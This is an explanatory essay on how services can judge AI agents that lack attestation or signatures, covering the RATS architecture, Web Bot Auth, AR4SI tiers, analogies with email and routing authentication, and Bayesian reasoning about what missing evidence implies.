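# How to treat an autonomous agent whose identity, configuration or behaviour cannot be verified

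## What attestation and provenance can show about an agent

An AI agent is software that acts on other systems for a person or organisation, with little or no step-by-step supervision. Agents fill in forms, place orders, book travel and write to customer service desks, and the systems that receive their requests often cannot tell whose agent is making them or what software it is. Attestation and provenance could help. An attestation is a signed statement, checkable by others, about an agent's identity, software or state. Provenance is the record of where a piece of software, an agent or an output came from and who produced it. In 2026 many agents have neither, so whoever receives their requests has to decide how to handle them without either record.

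Suppose an agent sends an online shop an unsigned message that gives an order number and asks for a refund. The shop might want to know who runs the agent, which could be the customer who placed the order, a company that handles returns for many customers, or a thief who has found the order number. It might also want to know what the agent consists of. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, divides an agent into a language model, a harness (the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back) and a scaffold (the tools, memory and services the model can use). The prompt (the instructions the model receives) should be included too, since the same model can do quite different things under different instructions. The shop might also ask how the agent has behaved, for example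 whether its earlier refund claims were valid.

A signature that matches a published key is evidence of an agent's identity. A network address is weaker evidence, as is the name that a program gives itself in its requests, which any other program can copy. Evidence of composition comes from measurements of the running software, which special hardware can sign. Evidence of behaviour comes from logs, test results and the shop's own records of past dealings.

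Evidence of behaviour is the hardest for a stranger to use. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, describe a company whose agent renews a cloud service. The cloud provider sees an authenticated request, but not the employee's original instruction, the limits on the agent, or whether some text that the agent read changed its task. The company can hand over a log, but it also controls that log, so the provider has no independent evidence of what happened. Published test results are also scarce. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on third-party testing for 23. The shop's own records avoid the problem that Li and Xia describe, but they are useful only if the shop can recognise the agent when it comes back, which requires some evidence of identity.

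### Attester, verifier and relying party

The standard vocabulary for this kind of checking comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Its RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence and reports a conclusion, and the relying party uses the conclusion to decide what to do. In the refund case, the shop is the relying party and the machine that runs the agent would be the attester. The verifier could be a separate company or the shop itself. The RFC also distinguishes trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about that system. The shop therefore still has to decide whether to trust the machine after a verifier has reported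 on its trustworthiness.

A hardware-backed check starts with a measurement of the software, typically a cryptographic hash, which is a short value that changes if anyone alters the software. When the machine starts, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system). The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system, which can in turn measure an application such as the agent. Each measurement happens before the measured software starts, and the hardware or the earlier layer protects the result so that the software cannot rewrite its own record. Finally, the machine signs the collected measurements with a private key that software outside the protected environment cannot read.

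The verifier needs a reason to believe that the signing key is inside genuine hardware, and the manufacturer supplies one by issuing a certificate for the matching public key. The verifier uses that certificate to check the signature. It then compares the measurements with reference values, which known software should produce, and checks that the evidence is recent rather than an old copy. Its report can range from approval to an explicit warning against the attester. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for the report to reach the relying party. In the passport model, the attester collects the report from the verifier and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the attester gives its raw evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the report.

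How much an attestation result reveals depends on the hardware. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft that builds on RFC 9334, distinguishes a security chip that keeps a running hash of measurements, a single process with encrypted memory, and a whole virtual machine that the host computer cannot read. Under the draft, an encrypted process or virtual machine must identify the exact software build it runs, but a security chip need not. Only an encrypted process must also name the organisation behind the build.

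For an AI agent, attestation could show quite firmly that the program on a machine is the one a given developer released. It would not show whether the program will make honest refund claims, because the same build can receive any number of different prompts, and a prompt that arrives after start-up appears in the evidence only if the machine measures it. The model also often runs elsewhere. The agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* mostly rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and apart from the frontier AI companies and Chinese developers, the makers of these agents do not run their own models. When an agent calls a model on another company's servers, a measurement of the agent's own machine covers nothing beyond the outgoing call. RFC 9334 allows for a composite attester, in which one component gathers evidence from several others, so the model's host could in principle contribute evidence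 if it agreed to.

### Web Bot Auth

Remote attestation deals mainly with an agent's composition, while Web Bot Auth, a newer protocol, deals with its identity. Meunier (2025) presented two early drafts to the IETF's HTTP working group in May 2025. The version described here is a working-group draft from September 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). Meunier works at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of websites, and Major works at Google.

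Suppose a returns company runs the refund agent and wants shops to recognise it. The company creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a file at an HTTPS address. By default that address is a reserved location on the company's domain, so whoever controls the domain is responsible for the file. The protocol also accepts other addresses, but a file at an arbitrary path does not represent the domain as a whole.

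When the agent writes to the shop, it signs selected parts of its request. It must cover at least the shop's host name or the full address of the page, together with the header that gives the location of the key. It adds the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier computed from the key and a label that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. The request then travels with three additional headers:

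- Signature-Agent gives the address where the company publishes its keys.
- Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, along with the times, the key identifier and the label.
- Signature holds the signature itself.

The shop reads these headers and looks for a stored copy of the key. If it has none, it fetches the file from the stated address over an encrypted connection, without following redirects, and picks out the key that matches the identifier. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request as it arrived and checks the signature against the key. A client can write any address in Signature-Agent, so the address is unverified until the shop has looked up the key, and the draft forbids the shop to base any policy on it before then.

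For security, the shop must store each key under the address that published it and never search by key alone. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key at his own address, wait for the shop to store it, and then sign requests with that key while naming the returns company's address. A shop that searched by key alone would find a valid key and attribute the requests to the returns company. The company could not notice or stop this, because the shop would never fetch the company's own file.

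### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the covered parts of the message were signed by someone who holds the private key matching the public key published at a given address. Meunier and Major note that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether the request is authorised.

All three matter for the refund. The encrypted connection shows which host served the key file, but not whether the host's owner is honest or is the business the shop has in mind. A thief can register a domain, publish a key and put a valid signature on every fraudulent claim. An honest returns company may also be acting without the customer's permission, or on an instruction the customer withdrew yesterday. The protocol does not authenticate human users, and it leaves delegation (one party's grant of authority to another) to separate specifications. If two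 services sign the same request, such as an agent and the remote browser that forwards its traffic, the second signature records the forwarding, not consent. Li and Xia distinguish more generally between whether a statement really comes from its issuer and whether the record is sufficient for a particular decision. They add that proof of identity does not establish authority unless another record ties that identity to the specific action.

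The signature also does not show that a language model was involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity just as well.

A signature that covers only the host name stays valid for any page, any type of request and any content on that host until it expires. The details of a refund claim would normally be in the request body, which the signature covers only if the agent adds a digest of the body and signs that too. The draft does not require this. Without it, someone who captured a signed request, say at an intermediary, could change the order number and send it again. For refunds, a shop would do well to require signatures that also cover the page, request type and body, though this hardly matters for ordinary page views.

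The signature is still useful, mostly because the address stays the same when the company replaces its keys. As long as a client keeps its address, the shop can connect today's request with last month's, limit the rate of requests from that address, or count how many claims from it turned out to be false. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest clients that want to be recognised, and they accept that an operator can abandon one address and set up another.

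The refund agent in the example has no signature, and in that case the draft lets the shop accept the request, refuse it, send it to a human or ask for a signature. Meunier and Major also argue that the recipient can infer nothing from a missing signature, including whether the sender is automated, human or evading anything. That is reasonable for today's web, where most requests carry no signature. It is less clear that it would still hold if nearly all honest agents signed.

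### Why the evidence is often absent

Only one of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. Seven published stable program names and network address ranges that a site could check. Six used names resembling that of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, which made their traffic look like a person's. For 21, the survey found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. These figures describe products, not traffic, and they date from before the working group took up the current draft, so the number of signing agents may well have grown. Traffic figures would be better but are hard to find. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a 2026 Cloudflare report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, puts non-human traffic at more than half of the total, but it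 gives no share for signed requests, and its non-human total includes crawlers of every kind as well as agents that act for a customer.

Part of the gap exists because the standards are new. The September text is still an IETF draft, and it expires in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. It also differs from earlier drafts in ways that affect working software. For example, it changes the format of the Signature-Agent header, and some deployments still send the old format. An honest developer may therefore not have implemented it yet. Some large services have already begun to check signatures. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a category of "signed agents" that the company recognises through Web Bot Auth, separate from its programme for verified bots. Cloudflare's own browser-rendering service does not qualify as a verified bot, but a website scanner built on that service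 does, because the scanner's owner directs its traffic. A signature can identify a platform without showing which of its customers is directing the agent.

Many agents work inside the customer's own browser, so the shop sees the customer's network address and login, and a normal browser. Signing is awkward there because the agent needs the private key when it makes a request, but it runs on a machine that the vendor does not control. If the vendor puts one shared key on every customer's machine, any customer might extract it and sign whatever they like. If each customer gets a separate key, sites can use it to track that person, as Meunier and Major warn. ChatGPT Agent avoids the problem by running on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, which may be one reason it was the agent that signed.

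Sites can still try to infer what an agent does not declare. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up test sites behind common defences such as CAPTCHAs, computational puzzles and Cloudflare's free tools, and sent six web agents to them between January and May 2026. An agent succeeded if it got through and submitted a form with an identifier that the page had generated for that visit. Some of the agents passed every defence. Yet the researchers could tell all six apart, from one another and from humans, by combining traces in the network connection, the request headers and the browser. The agents' attempts at disguise often made them easier to spot. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) presents another such framework. These fingerprints can suggest which product is running, but two people who run the same product in the same way will look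 much alike, even if one of them is a thief. Six agents on purpose-built sites are also a small sample, and developers can change their products.

The last obstacle is the lack of common infrastructure between organisations. Reid and colleagues describe the open internet as an environment where agents meet without a central governing authority, and they list agent identity standards among the gaps. Before the shop can accept hardware attestation reports, it has to store the key of a verifier it trusts, and the verifier needs reference values for the agent's software. A shop that has never dealt with the agent's operator probably has neither arrangement. Even with both, 23 of the 30 agents in the index are closed-source products, so for those a matching measurement would only identify a build whose code outsiders cannot inspect. Web Bot Auth also defines no way for one site to pass its assessment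 of an agent to another. If the refund agent has made false claims at ten other shops, this shop will not learn of it unless the shops have set up their own channel.

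## Kinds of missing evidence

When the refund agent's message arrives without a signature or an attestation, the shop knows only that the evidence is missing. Evidence can be missing for different reasons, and the reason affects what the shop can infer about the agent and what it can do next.

| Kind of absence | Example | What reaches the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Never produced | The developer has not added request signing to the product | Nothing |
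| Impossible for this agent | The agent runs in a browser on a laptop without attestation hardware | Nothing |
| Withheld | The operator could send a report on the agent's software but has switched it off | Nothing |
| Removed in transit | A proxy in the customer's office deletes headers it does not recognise | Nothing, or fragments |
| Out of date | The request waited in a queue and its signature expired an hour ago | A genuine but old signature |
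| Unreadable type | The evidence comes from a new processor that the verifier does not support | Evidence without a conclusion |
| Verifier fault | The verifier crashes while the shop waits for its report | Evidence without a report |

If no evidence arrives, the shop sees the same plain request whether the developer is behind schedule, the laptop lacks the hardware, the operator is hiding a bad report or a proxy has deleted the headers. An unfinished product may well sign its requests next year, but an agent in a browser may never do so, and a shop that insists on a signature will then always refuse it. The shop would do better to check the agent's claim another way, for example by writing to the email address on the order. Whoever runs a faulty proxy needs to repair it, though an attacker can also remove headers on purpose. An operator who chooses to withhold a report may be doing so for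 privacy.

The shop can sometimes narrow down why evidence is missing. An agent that signed its requests last week can presumably sign today, and the shop can always ask for a signature and see whether the agent provides one. The shop has more information when evidence arrives but can't be verified. It can ask for a new signature if the old one has expired, or try again later if the verifier is down. If the verifier can't read that type of evidence, the shop needs to update the verifier or use a different one.

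Invalid evidence is different, because the verifier completed the check and the evidence failed it. The signature might name the returns company but not match the company's key, or two reports about the same machine might contradict each other. A failed check shows that something is wrong with the message, but not always with its sender, since a proxy that rewrites a signed header also breaks the signature. Evidence can be valid and still count against the agent, as when a properly signed report shows that the machine is running a known malicious program.

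### How AR4SI records a gap

The draft by Voit and colleagues, known as AR4SI, gives verifiers a common format for their reports. The details here come from the version of May 2026. A report can contain up to eight claims about the attester: its identity, configuration, running programs, files, hardware, the secrecy of its memory, the secrecy of its storage and the sources of its data. Each claim is a whole number from −128 to 127, which puts it in one of four tiers:

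- None (−1, 0 and 1) means that the verifier asserts nothing about this aspect.
- Affirming (2 to 31) means that the verifier supports the attester on this aspect.
- Warning (32 to 95) means that the verifier has found a reason for caution.
- Contraindicated (96 to 127) means that the verifier considers the attester explicitly untrustworthy in this respect.

The remaining negative numbers cover the same last three tiers, but for reasons the draft does not standardise. If values from several tiers apply, the verifier must report the worst.

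In the None tier, a value of 0 means the evidence was insufficient for a conclusion. A value of 1 means the evidence contained elements the verifier could not evaluate, for example because it was of the wrong type or the verifier understood only part of a composite attester. A value of −1 means the verifier malfunctioned. Most other kinds of missing evidence result in either a 0 or no claim, and under the draft a relying party's policy should not distinguish between a 0 and a missing claim.

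Suppose one refund agent runs on a machine whose only attestation hardware is a security chip. Voit and colleagues do not recommend using such a chip to support claims about memory secrecy, so the verifier leaves out the entry for memory secrecy. In the draft's data format, a missing entry means that the category does not apply to the evidence. Another refund agent runs on an encrypted virtual machine and could have supplied its configuration, but it sent too little, so the verifier gives that entry a 0. The shop should treat the 0 as it would treat a blank, but then it can't tell whether an agent was unable to provide the evidence or didn't provide enough. This matters because asking for more evidence might help with the virtual machine but would not help with the chip.

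The rule has a reasonable defence. Voit and colleagues want to keep policies simple by including only values that could lead to different decisions, and a shop that requires an affirmed claim has not received one whether the value is blank or 0. Also, if shops were more lenient towards a blank than towards a 0, an operator with something to hide would send no configuration evidence instead of a partial set.

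The shop can also recover part of the lost information by learning what type of hardware is attesting. The draft recommends that relying parties ask for evidence of the hardware's type, and its appendix lists the claims that each type can support. If the shop knows the hardware is a security chip, it can infer that the chip can't support a claim about the secrecy of memory.

Some gaps fall outside the None tier. If security-relevant parts of the configuration are unavailable to the verifier, the claim can take the value 36, which is a Warning. Data from unattested sources also gets a Warning, which would apply to almost any AI agent that reads web pages or customers' emails. If the verifier expects to recognise the hardware but does not, the value is 97, which is Contraindicated. Evidence that fails its cryptographic check gets 99, which is in the same tier. The severity of a gap therefore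 depends a good deal on whether the verifier expected to find something there.

When a relying party, such as a shop, receives a verifier's report through the agent, it checks the verifier's signature and whether the report is tied to its own fresh challenge. If either check fails, or too much time has passed since the verifier's appraisal, the shop treats the report as if it contained no claims. The agent can then use only those parts of the service for which the shop requires no claims. This is a sensible rule for access because the shop often cannot tell who damaged a report. The shop should still log the reason, since repeated forged reports suggest an attack, while repeated stale ones suggest an outage.

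### Absence and failure in older protocols

Internet engineers had this problem long before AI agents, for example in routing. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which blocks of addresses they can reach. A network can announce a block that belongs to somebody else, so the holder of a block can publish a signed authorisation that names the network allowed to announce it. *BGP Prefix Origin Validation* (Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues, 2013) defines three states for an announced route. It is Valid if an authorisation matches it, Invalid if at least one authorisation covers the addresses but none matches, and NotFound if no authorisation covers them. RFC 6483, a related IETF document, calls uncovered routes "unknown" and explains that nobody can reliably classify them as invalid while the authorisation system is only partly deployed.

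In *Origin Validation Operation Based on the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)*, Bush (2014) advises network operators to prefer Valid routes, use NotFound routes with lower preference, and generally not use Invalid routes. Bush expected coverage to remain incomplete for a long time, so refusing NotFound routes would have cut off much of the internet.

The lower preference may not achieve much, as participants pointed out in *Re: Last Call* (2014), an IETF mailing list exchange. If no authorisation covers a block, every route to that block is NotFound and loses the same amount of preference, so their ranking stays the same. A shop that ranks signed refund claims above unsigned ones has a similar problem if it eventually pays both.

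NotFound is also ambiguous. It can mean either that there is no record or that the router has not checked for one, because Mohapatra and colleagues recommend it as the initial state for unchecked routes. RFC 8481, a later IETF update, reports that some vendors misunderstood which routes to validate, and clarifies that routers should set a state for every route.

Bush also describes how one organisation can cause another's missing authorisation to be treated as a failed check. Suppose a provider holds a large block of addresses and its customers announce parts of it from their own networks. As long as nobody publishes an authorisation, the customers' routes are NotFound. If the provider then publishes one for the whole block that names only its own network, the customers' routes become Invalid, even though the customers changed nothing. Bush therefore requires the provider to make sure first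 that its customers have correct authorisations. Similarly, if a company announced that all its agents sign their requests, unsigned requests from a department that had not yet started signing could be treated as failures rather than as missing evidence.

The rules for email are more lenient about failed verification. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), a domain signs its outgoing messages. Under the IETF's *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, a receiver should treat a message that has only bad signatures as if it were unsigned, because a signature can break in transit through no fault of the signer. Mailing lists, for example, often add a footer or change the subject line. In *Doubts about DKIM verification RFC6376*, a question on a technical forum, the questioner objects that a bad signature is an explicit sign of a problem. But a penalty for bad signatures would mostly affect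 honest mail altered in transit, because spammers can send their messages unsigned or sign them correctly with a newly bought domain.

Mail software can still record the difference. The mail server code at xmox.nl uses "none" for a message without a signature and "fail" for one with an invalid signature. The standard, as quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2018), also allows an exception to the rule. If a sender has agreed in advance to send only signed messages, a receiver may reject a message whose signature is missing or does not verify. An unreachable key server is a separate case.

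DMARC, a companion standard, lets the owner of a domain make a similar commitment to everyone at once by publishing a record with instructions for handling mail that uses the domain without authentication. The latest version, RFC 9989, came out on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). If a domain has no such record, the IETF forbids receivers to apply DMARC to its mail. If it has one, a message fails unless it carries an authenticated domain that matches its "From" address. DMARC treats a missing signature the same as a broken one. If the receiver cannot complete the lookup, the message neither passes nor fails. The receiver can then deliver it (failing open) or ask the sender to try again later (failing closed).

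Even a failed DMARC check is not conclusive, because legitimate forwarded mail sometimes fails too. Receivers should therefore not reject a message solely because the domain owner has asked them to reject failures. Owners usually start by requesting no action and collecting reports on their own mail, possibly for many months, before they request anything stricter. This gives them time to find legitimate servers they had forgotten.

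DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the records that translate domain names into addresses, treats missing evidence most carefully. Under RFC 4033, lookup software classes a domain as "insecure" if the level above it, such as .org, supplies signed proof that the domain does not use signatures. If the level above indicates that signatures should exist, but they are missing, expired or wrong, the data is "bogus" and the user normally gets an error. An attacker therefore cannot make a signed domain look unsigned just by deleting its signatures. DNSSEC treats expired evidence as failed, whereas AR4SI treats a stale report as empty. Both treat evidence of an unreadable type as missing. In DNSSEC, software that supports none of a domain's signing methods treats the domain as unsigned.

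In all these protocols, missing evidence counts as a failure when somebody with authority over a name has indicated that the evidence should exist. Such commitments are rare for agents. A returns company that publishes a key for Web Bot Auth has shown that it can sign requests, but it has not promised to sign all of them. It could make that promise separately, and shops could then reject unsigned requests in its name. The promise would not help with the refund agent, which does not name a company. An email's receiver can look up a DMARC policy because every valid email must have a "From" address, but an agent's request need not have an equivalent.

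The same need for a stated expectation arises with logs. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, proposes a measure of coverage for the events that an agent is supposed to record:

C = M / N_expected

Here N_expected is the number of events that should appear under an independent policy, and M is the number of those with at least one validated record. If an agent should have logged 50 refund approvals and 40 are there, C is 40/50, or 0.8. If the shop took the expected number from the log itself, it would count 40 out of 40 and find no gap. Brömme adds that even a C of 1 does not prove a log complete, because the policy may not list every event that mattered.

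### Ignorance and disbelief

A shop that converts its evidence into a single trust score can easily lose these distinctions again. Subjective logic, a formal system developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, keeps them by using three numbers. For the statement "this agent's refund claims are honest", the shop has a degree of belief *b*, a degree of disbelief *d* and a degree of uncertainty *u*, where

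b + d + u = 1.

It also has a base rate *a*, which is the probability it would give the statement if it had no evidence about this particular agent. The expected trust is then

P = b + a × u.

An unknown agent has the values (0, 0, 1). With a base rate of 0.5, its expected trust is 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An agent that made honest claims in half of a very large number of trials has the values (0.5, 0.5, 0), and its expected trust is also 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The shop knows nothing about the unknown agent, but it knows from the trials that the other one is unreliable.

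New evidence changes expected trust in the unknown agent much more than in the well-known one. In the usual version of subjective logic, *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones give belief *b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and uncertainty *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). The well-known agent, with 500 good and 500 bad claims, has a *u* of about 0.002. If each agent now makes one false claim, the unknown agent's values become (0, 1/3, 2/3) and its expected trust drops from 0.5 to 0.33, while the well-known agent's drops from 0.5 to 0.4995.

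Changing the base rate also affects the two agents differently. If the shop learns that 95% of agents of this kind make honest claims, the unknown agent's expected trust rises to 0.95, while the well-known agent's rises to only about 0.501. An agent without any record has an expected trust equal to the base rate, so it matters a lot which group of agents that rate comes from. The figure of 0.5 is a convention rather than a measured rate. The right group might be agents in general or only those that do not sign, and the two rates could differ.

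If the shop has to decide on a single refund, with no chance to learn more, the two agents with a score of 0.5 are equally risky. The distinction matters because the shop usually can learn more. It could let the unknown agent handle a few cheap returns and watch the results. Doing the same with an agent whose record already covers a thousand claims would waste money. Ordinary Bayesian statistics gives the same results if the shop keeps a full probability distribution for each agent, so subjective logic is mainly a compact notation. A single score is not enough in either system.

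AR4SI's tiers correspond roughly to the three numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. An Affirming claim is a reason for belief, a Contraindicated claim is a reason for disbelief, and a claim in the None tier leaves the uncertainty unchanged. A broken DKIM signature also leaves the uncertainty largely unchanged, because signatures usually break for innocent reasons.

One service that rates AI agents has described what happens when a score doesn't account for missing evidence. Its first scoring system covered 974,000 agents and gave a default of 2.5 to every aspect for which it had no data, which was 98% of them. As a result, 84.6% of the agents had total scores between 2.0 and 2.9, and none scored above 4.0. A customer who saw a 2.5 could not tell whether the agent was mediocre or the service had no data on it. The system also added small offsets computed from each agent's identifier,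 so some of the visible differences between agents were noise. These are the service's own figures and have not been independently checked, but the mechanism is plausible because an average that consists almost entirely of one constant will be close to that constant.

The service said it would leave out aspects with missing data, shift their weight to the rest, and label agents that have no real data at all. The label is a clear improvement, but shifting the weight is more questionable. Suppose an agent scores 4.5 for documentation and would score 1.5 for security if anybody tested it. With equal weights, its full score would be 3.0, but without a security test it gets 4.5. The method assumes that the missing aspects would have scored like the rest, and it rewards operators who withhold bad results.

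### Missing at random and missing because of the value

The statistician Donald Rubin set out in 1976 when an assumption of this kind is safe. Data are missing at random if the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself, given everything we can observe. Otherwise, the missingness is informative. Suppose older people skip a survey question about income more often than younger people do. The answers are still missing at random if rich and poor people of the same age skip the question equally often, but not if the rich skip it more than poor people of the same age.

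For an unattested agent, the missing value is whatever the attestation would have shown, such as whether somebody has altered the software. A shop might deal with 1,000 agents on cloud servers, of which 2% run altered software, and 1,000 agents in customers' browsers, of which 6% do. Suppose 90% of the cloud agents and 5% of the browser agents supply attestations, and that within each group, altered and unaltered agents do so at the same rate. Of the 1,050 agents without attestations, 59 (5.6%) then run altered software, compared with 21 (2.2%) of the 950 with them. This difference comes entirely from the type of agent, because browser agents are both less likely to supply attestations and more likely to run altered software. If the shop can tell the two types apart, it learns nothing more from a missing attestation, since the rate of alteration among agents without one is still 2% for cloud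 agents and 6% for browser agents.

If operators of cloud agents switch off attestation when they have altered the software, then missing attestation is evidence of alteration within that group, and cloud agents without attestation are more dangerous than cloud agents in general. How much more dangerous depends on how often unaltered cloud agents also lack attestation.

The reason evidence is missing gives a first guess about whether its absence is informative. A verifier that crashes at random loses favourable and unfavourable evidence alike, unless somebody can make it crash on purpose. Evidence that is missing because the hardware can't produce it is probably close to missing at random once the shop knows the type of device, although a thief can choose such a device to avoid producing evidence. Deliberate withholding is the most likely to be informative, but an operator who never sends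 reports for privacy reasons withholds them whatever they would show.

The shop cannot settle the question from the attestations it receives, because they cover only the agents that sent them, so it needs other information about the silent ones. For example, it could pick one in twenty unattested refund claims at random, check each by hand against the delivery records and contact the customer, then compare the share of false claims with the share among attested agents of the same type. Delivery records are useful for this because the agent's operator does not control them. If the shop relied on operators' answers instead, some operators would not reply, and the shop would face the same question about the missing replies.

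## How much an absent attestation should change a probability

Once the shop has checked a sample of refund claims by hand, it can estimate how often honest agents and harmful agents (those that make false refund claims) supply an attestation. It can then calculate how much a missing attestation should change the probability that a new agent is harmful. An agent is called silent if the shop receives no attestation from it. An attestation that arrives but fails its check is a different observation, with its own rates.

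The calculation needs three numbers:

- P(harmful), the prior, is the probability that the agent is harmful, as the shop judges it before it looks for an attestation.
- *a*, the coverage, is the share of honest agents that attest.
- *b* is the share of harmful agents that attest.

These letters have nothing to do with the *a* and *b* of subjective logic.

### The likelihood ratio of silence

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an agent is harmful, given that it is silent:

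P(harmful | silent) = P(silent | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(silent)

The vertical bar means "given that". The same equation holds with "honest" in place of "harmful". Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(silent), which appears in both, and leaves

P(harmful | silent) / P(honest | silent) = [P(harmful) / P(honest)] × [P(silent | harmful) / P(silent | honest)]

The left side is the odds that a silent agent is harmful. The first bracket is the odds before the shop noticed the silence. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable silence is if the agent is harmful than if it is honest. Harmful agents are silent at a rate of 1 − *b* and honest ones at a rate of 1 − *a*, so

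likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − *b*) / (1 − *a*)

If both kinds of agent are silent equally often, the ratio is 1 and the shop should not change its opinion.

Suppose 10,000 agents send claims and 1% of them, or 100, are harmful. None of the harmful agents attests. If coverage is 5%, 495 of the 9,900 honest agents attest and 9,405 are silent. The shop therefore sees 9,505 silent agents, of which 100 are harmful, so the probability that a silent agent is harmful is 1.05%, barely above the 1% for all agents.

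If 95% of the 9,900 honest agents attest, 495 do not. If none of the 100 harmful agents attest, the probability that an agent without an attestation is harmful is 16.8% (100 of 595). If half of the harmful agents attest, the probability falls to 9.2% (50 of 545).

| Coverage among honest agents | Silent honest agents | Silent agent is harmful, if no harmful agent attests | Silent agent is harmful, if half of harmful agents attest |
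|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,405 | 1.05% | 0.53% |
| 50% | 4,950 | 1.98% | 1.00% |
| 80% | 1,980 | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| 95% | 495 | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 50.3% | 33.6% |

The likelihood ratio in these results depends mostly on coverage. Raising coverage from 5% to 95% makes the ratio 19 times larger, while letting half of the harmful agents attest only halves it. The last few points of coverage matter most, because 1 − *a* is then close to zero and even a small change is a large fraction of it. The rate *b* becomes important when it gets close to *a*. If 95% of harmful agents attested too, a missing attestation would not change the probability at all, even at 95% coverage.

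The last column starts below 1% because harmful agents there attest ten times as often as honest ones. An agent without an attestation is then less likely than average to be harmful, and an attested one has a 9.2% probability of being harmful. This could happen if fraudsters adopted a new signing standard before honest developers did.

### The same rule in different years

Email shows how much coverage can change. Crocker (2011), in *DKIM Signatures*, advised receivers not to reject a message solely because it had no signature, since this would cause severe interoperability problems. By 2013, 91.4% of non-spam email sent to Gmail came from senders that used DKIM or SPF, a standard that lets a domain list the servers allowed to send its mail (The Next Web, *Google says 91.4% of non-spam emails sent to Gmail users are now*, 2013). A February 2016 update to Google's *Internet-wide efforts to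 fight email phishing are working* (2013) puts the share at 97.4%.

If no spam had carried authentication, its absence would have had a likelihood ratio of 11.6 at the earlier coverage and 38.5 at the later one, so six percentage points of extra coverage would have more than tripled the ratio. Both values are upper limits because spammers can also authenticate their mail. If half of spam had been authenticated, the ratios would have been half as large.

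Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received fell by 75% after Google began to require some form of authentication in 2022. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* states that anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them since February 2024, and that Google began to step up rejections in November 2025. A rule that would have blocked much honest mail in 2011 had become reasonable for large senders about a decade later. Google probably caused part of this change itself, because a requirement gives honest senders a reason to authenticate.

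The Gmail percentages are shares of messages, not senders, so they mostly describe large senders. A sports club with its own old mail server may belong to a group that signs much less of its mail, in which case a missing signature on its newsletter should change the probability less.

The available figures for AI agents look more like the first row of the table. One of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* signed its requests. If honest agents in general signed at that rate, the likelihood ratio of a missing signature would be at most 1.03. The share of requests that are signed could differ from the share of products that sign, but it would have to be many times higher before a missing signature alone made a refund claim much more suspicious.

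### Why silence must lower trust if attestation raises it

Every agent either attests or is silent, so the prior is an average of the two posteriors (the probabilities after the shop has looked), weighted by how common each case is:

P(harmful) = P(attests) × P(harmful | attests) + P(silent) × P(harmful | silent)

Suppose some agents attest, the rest are silent, and an attestation raises trust, so P(harmful | attests) is below P(harmful). P(harmful) is a weighted average of P(harmful | attests) and P(harmful | silent). Since the first is below that average, the second must be above it, so silence lowers trust. *The Bayes Who Wasn't There* quotes a compact version of this proof by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

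The same equation also gives the size of the change. Rearranged, it becomes

P(silent) × [P(harmful | silent) − P(harmful)] = P(attests) × [P(harmful) − P(harmful | attests)]

In the worked population with 5% coverage, an attestation lowers the probability of harm from 1% to zero. Only 4.95% of all agents attest, and the offsetting increase is spread over the other 95.05%, so silence raises the probability by just 0.05 percentage points. With 95% coverage, 94.05% of agents attest and 5.95% are silent. An attestation still lowers the probability by one point, but silence now raises it by 15.8 points.

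A shop owner also makes an error somewhere if he grows more suspicious whether or not an agent is signed, thinking that unsigned agents are hiding something and signed agents are in disguise, unless his prior was too low to begin with. The essay collection Read the Sequences applies this reasoning to wartime fears of a "Fifth Column" of Japanese-American saboteurs. A lack of sabotage does not prove that no such group exists, but it does make one less probable.

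### "Signed requests earn trust"

The May 2026 version of specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*, a guide for people who run websites, advised, "Signed requests earn trust; unsigned ones do not lose it." As a statement about belief, this is inconsistent. If a website trusts an agent more after seeing that it signed a request, it must trust an agent at least slightly less after seeing that it did not.

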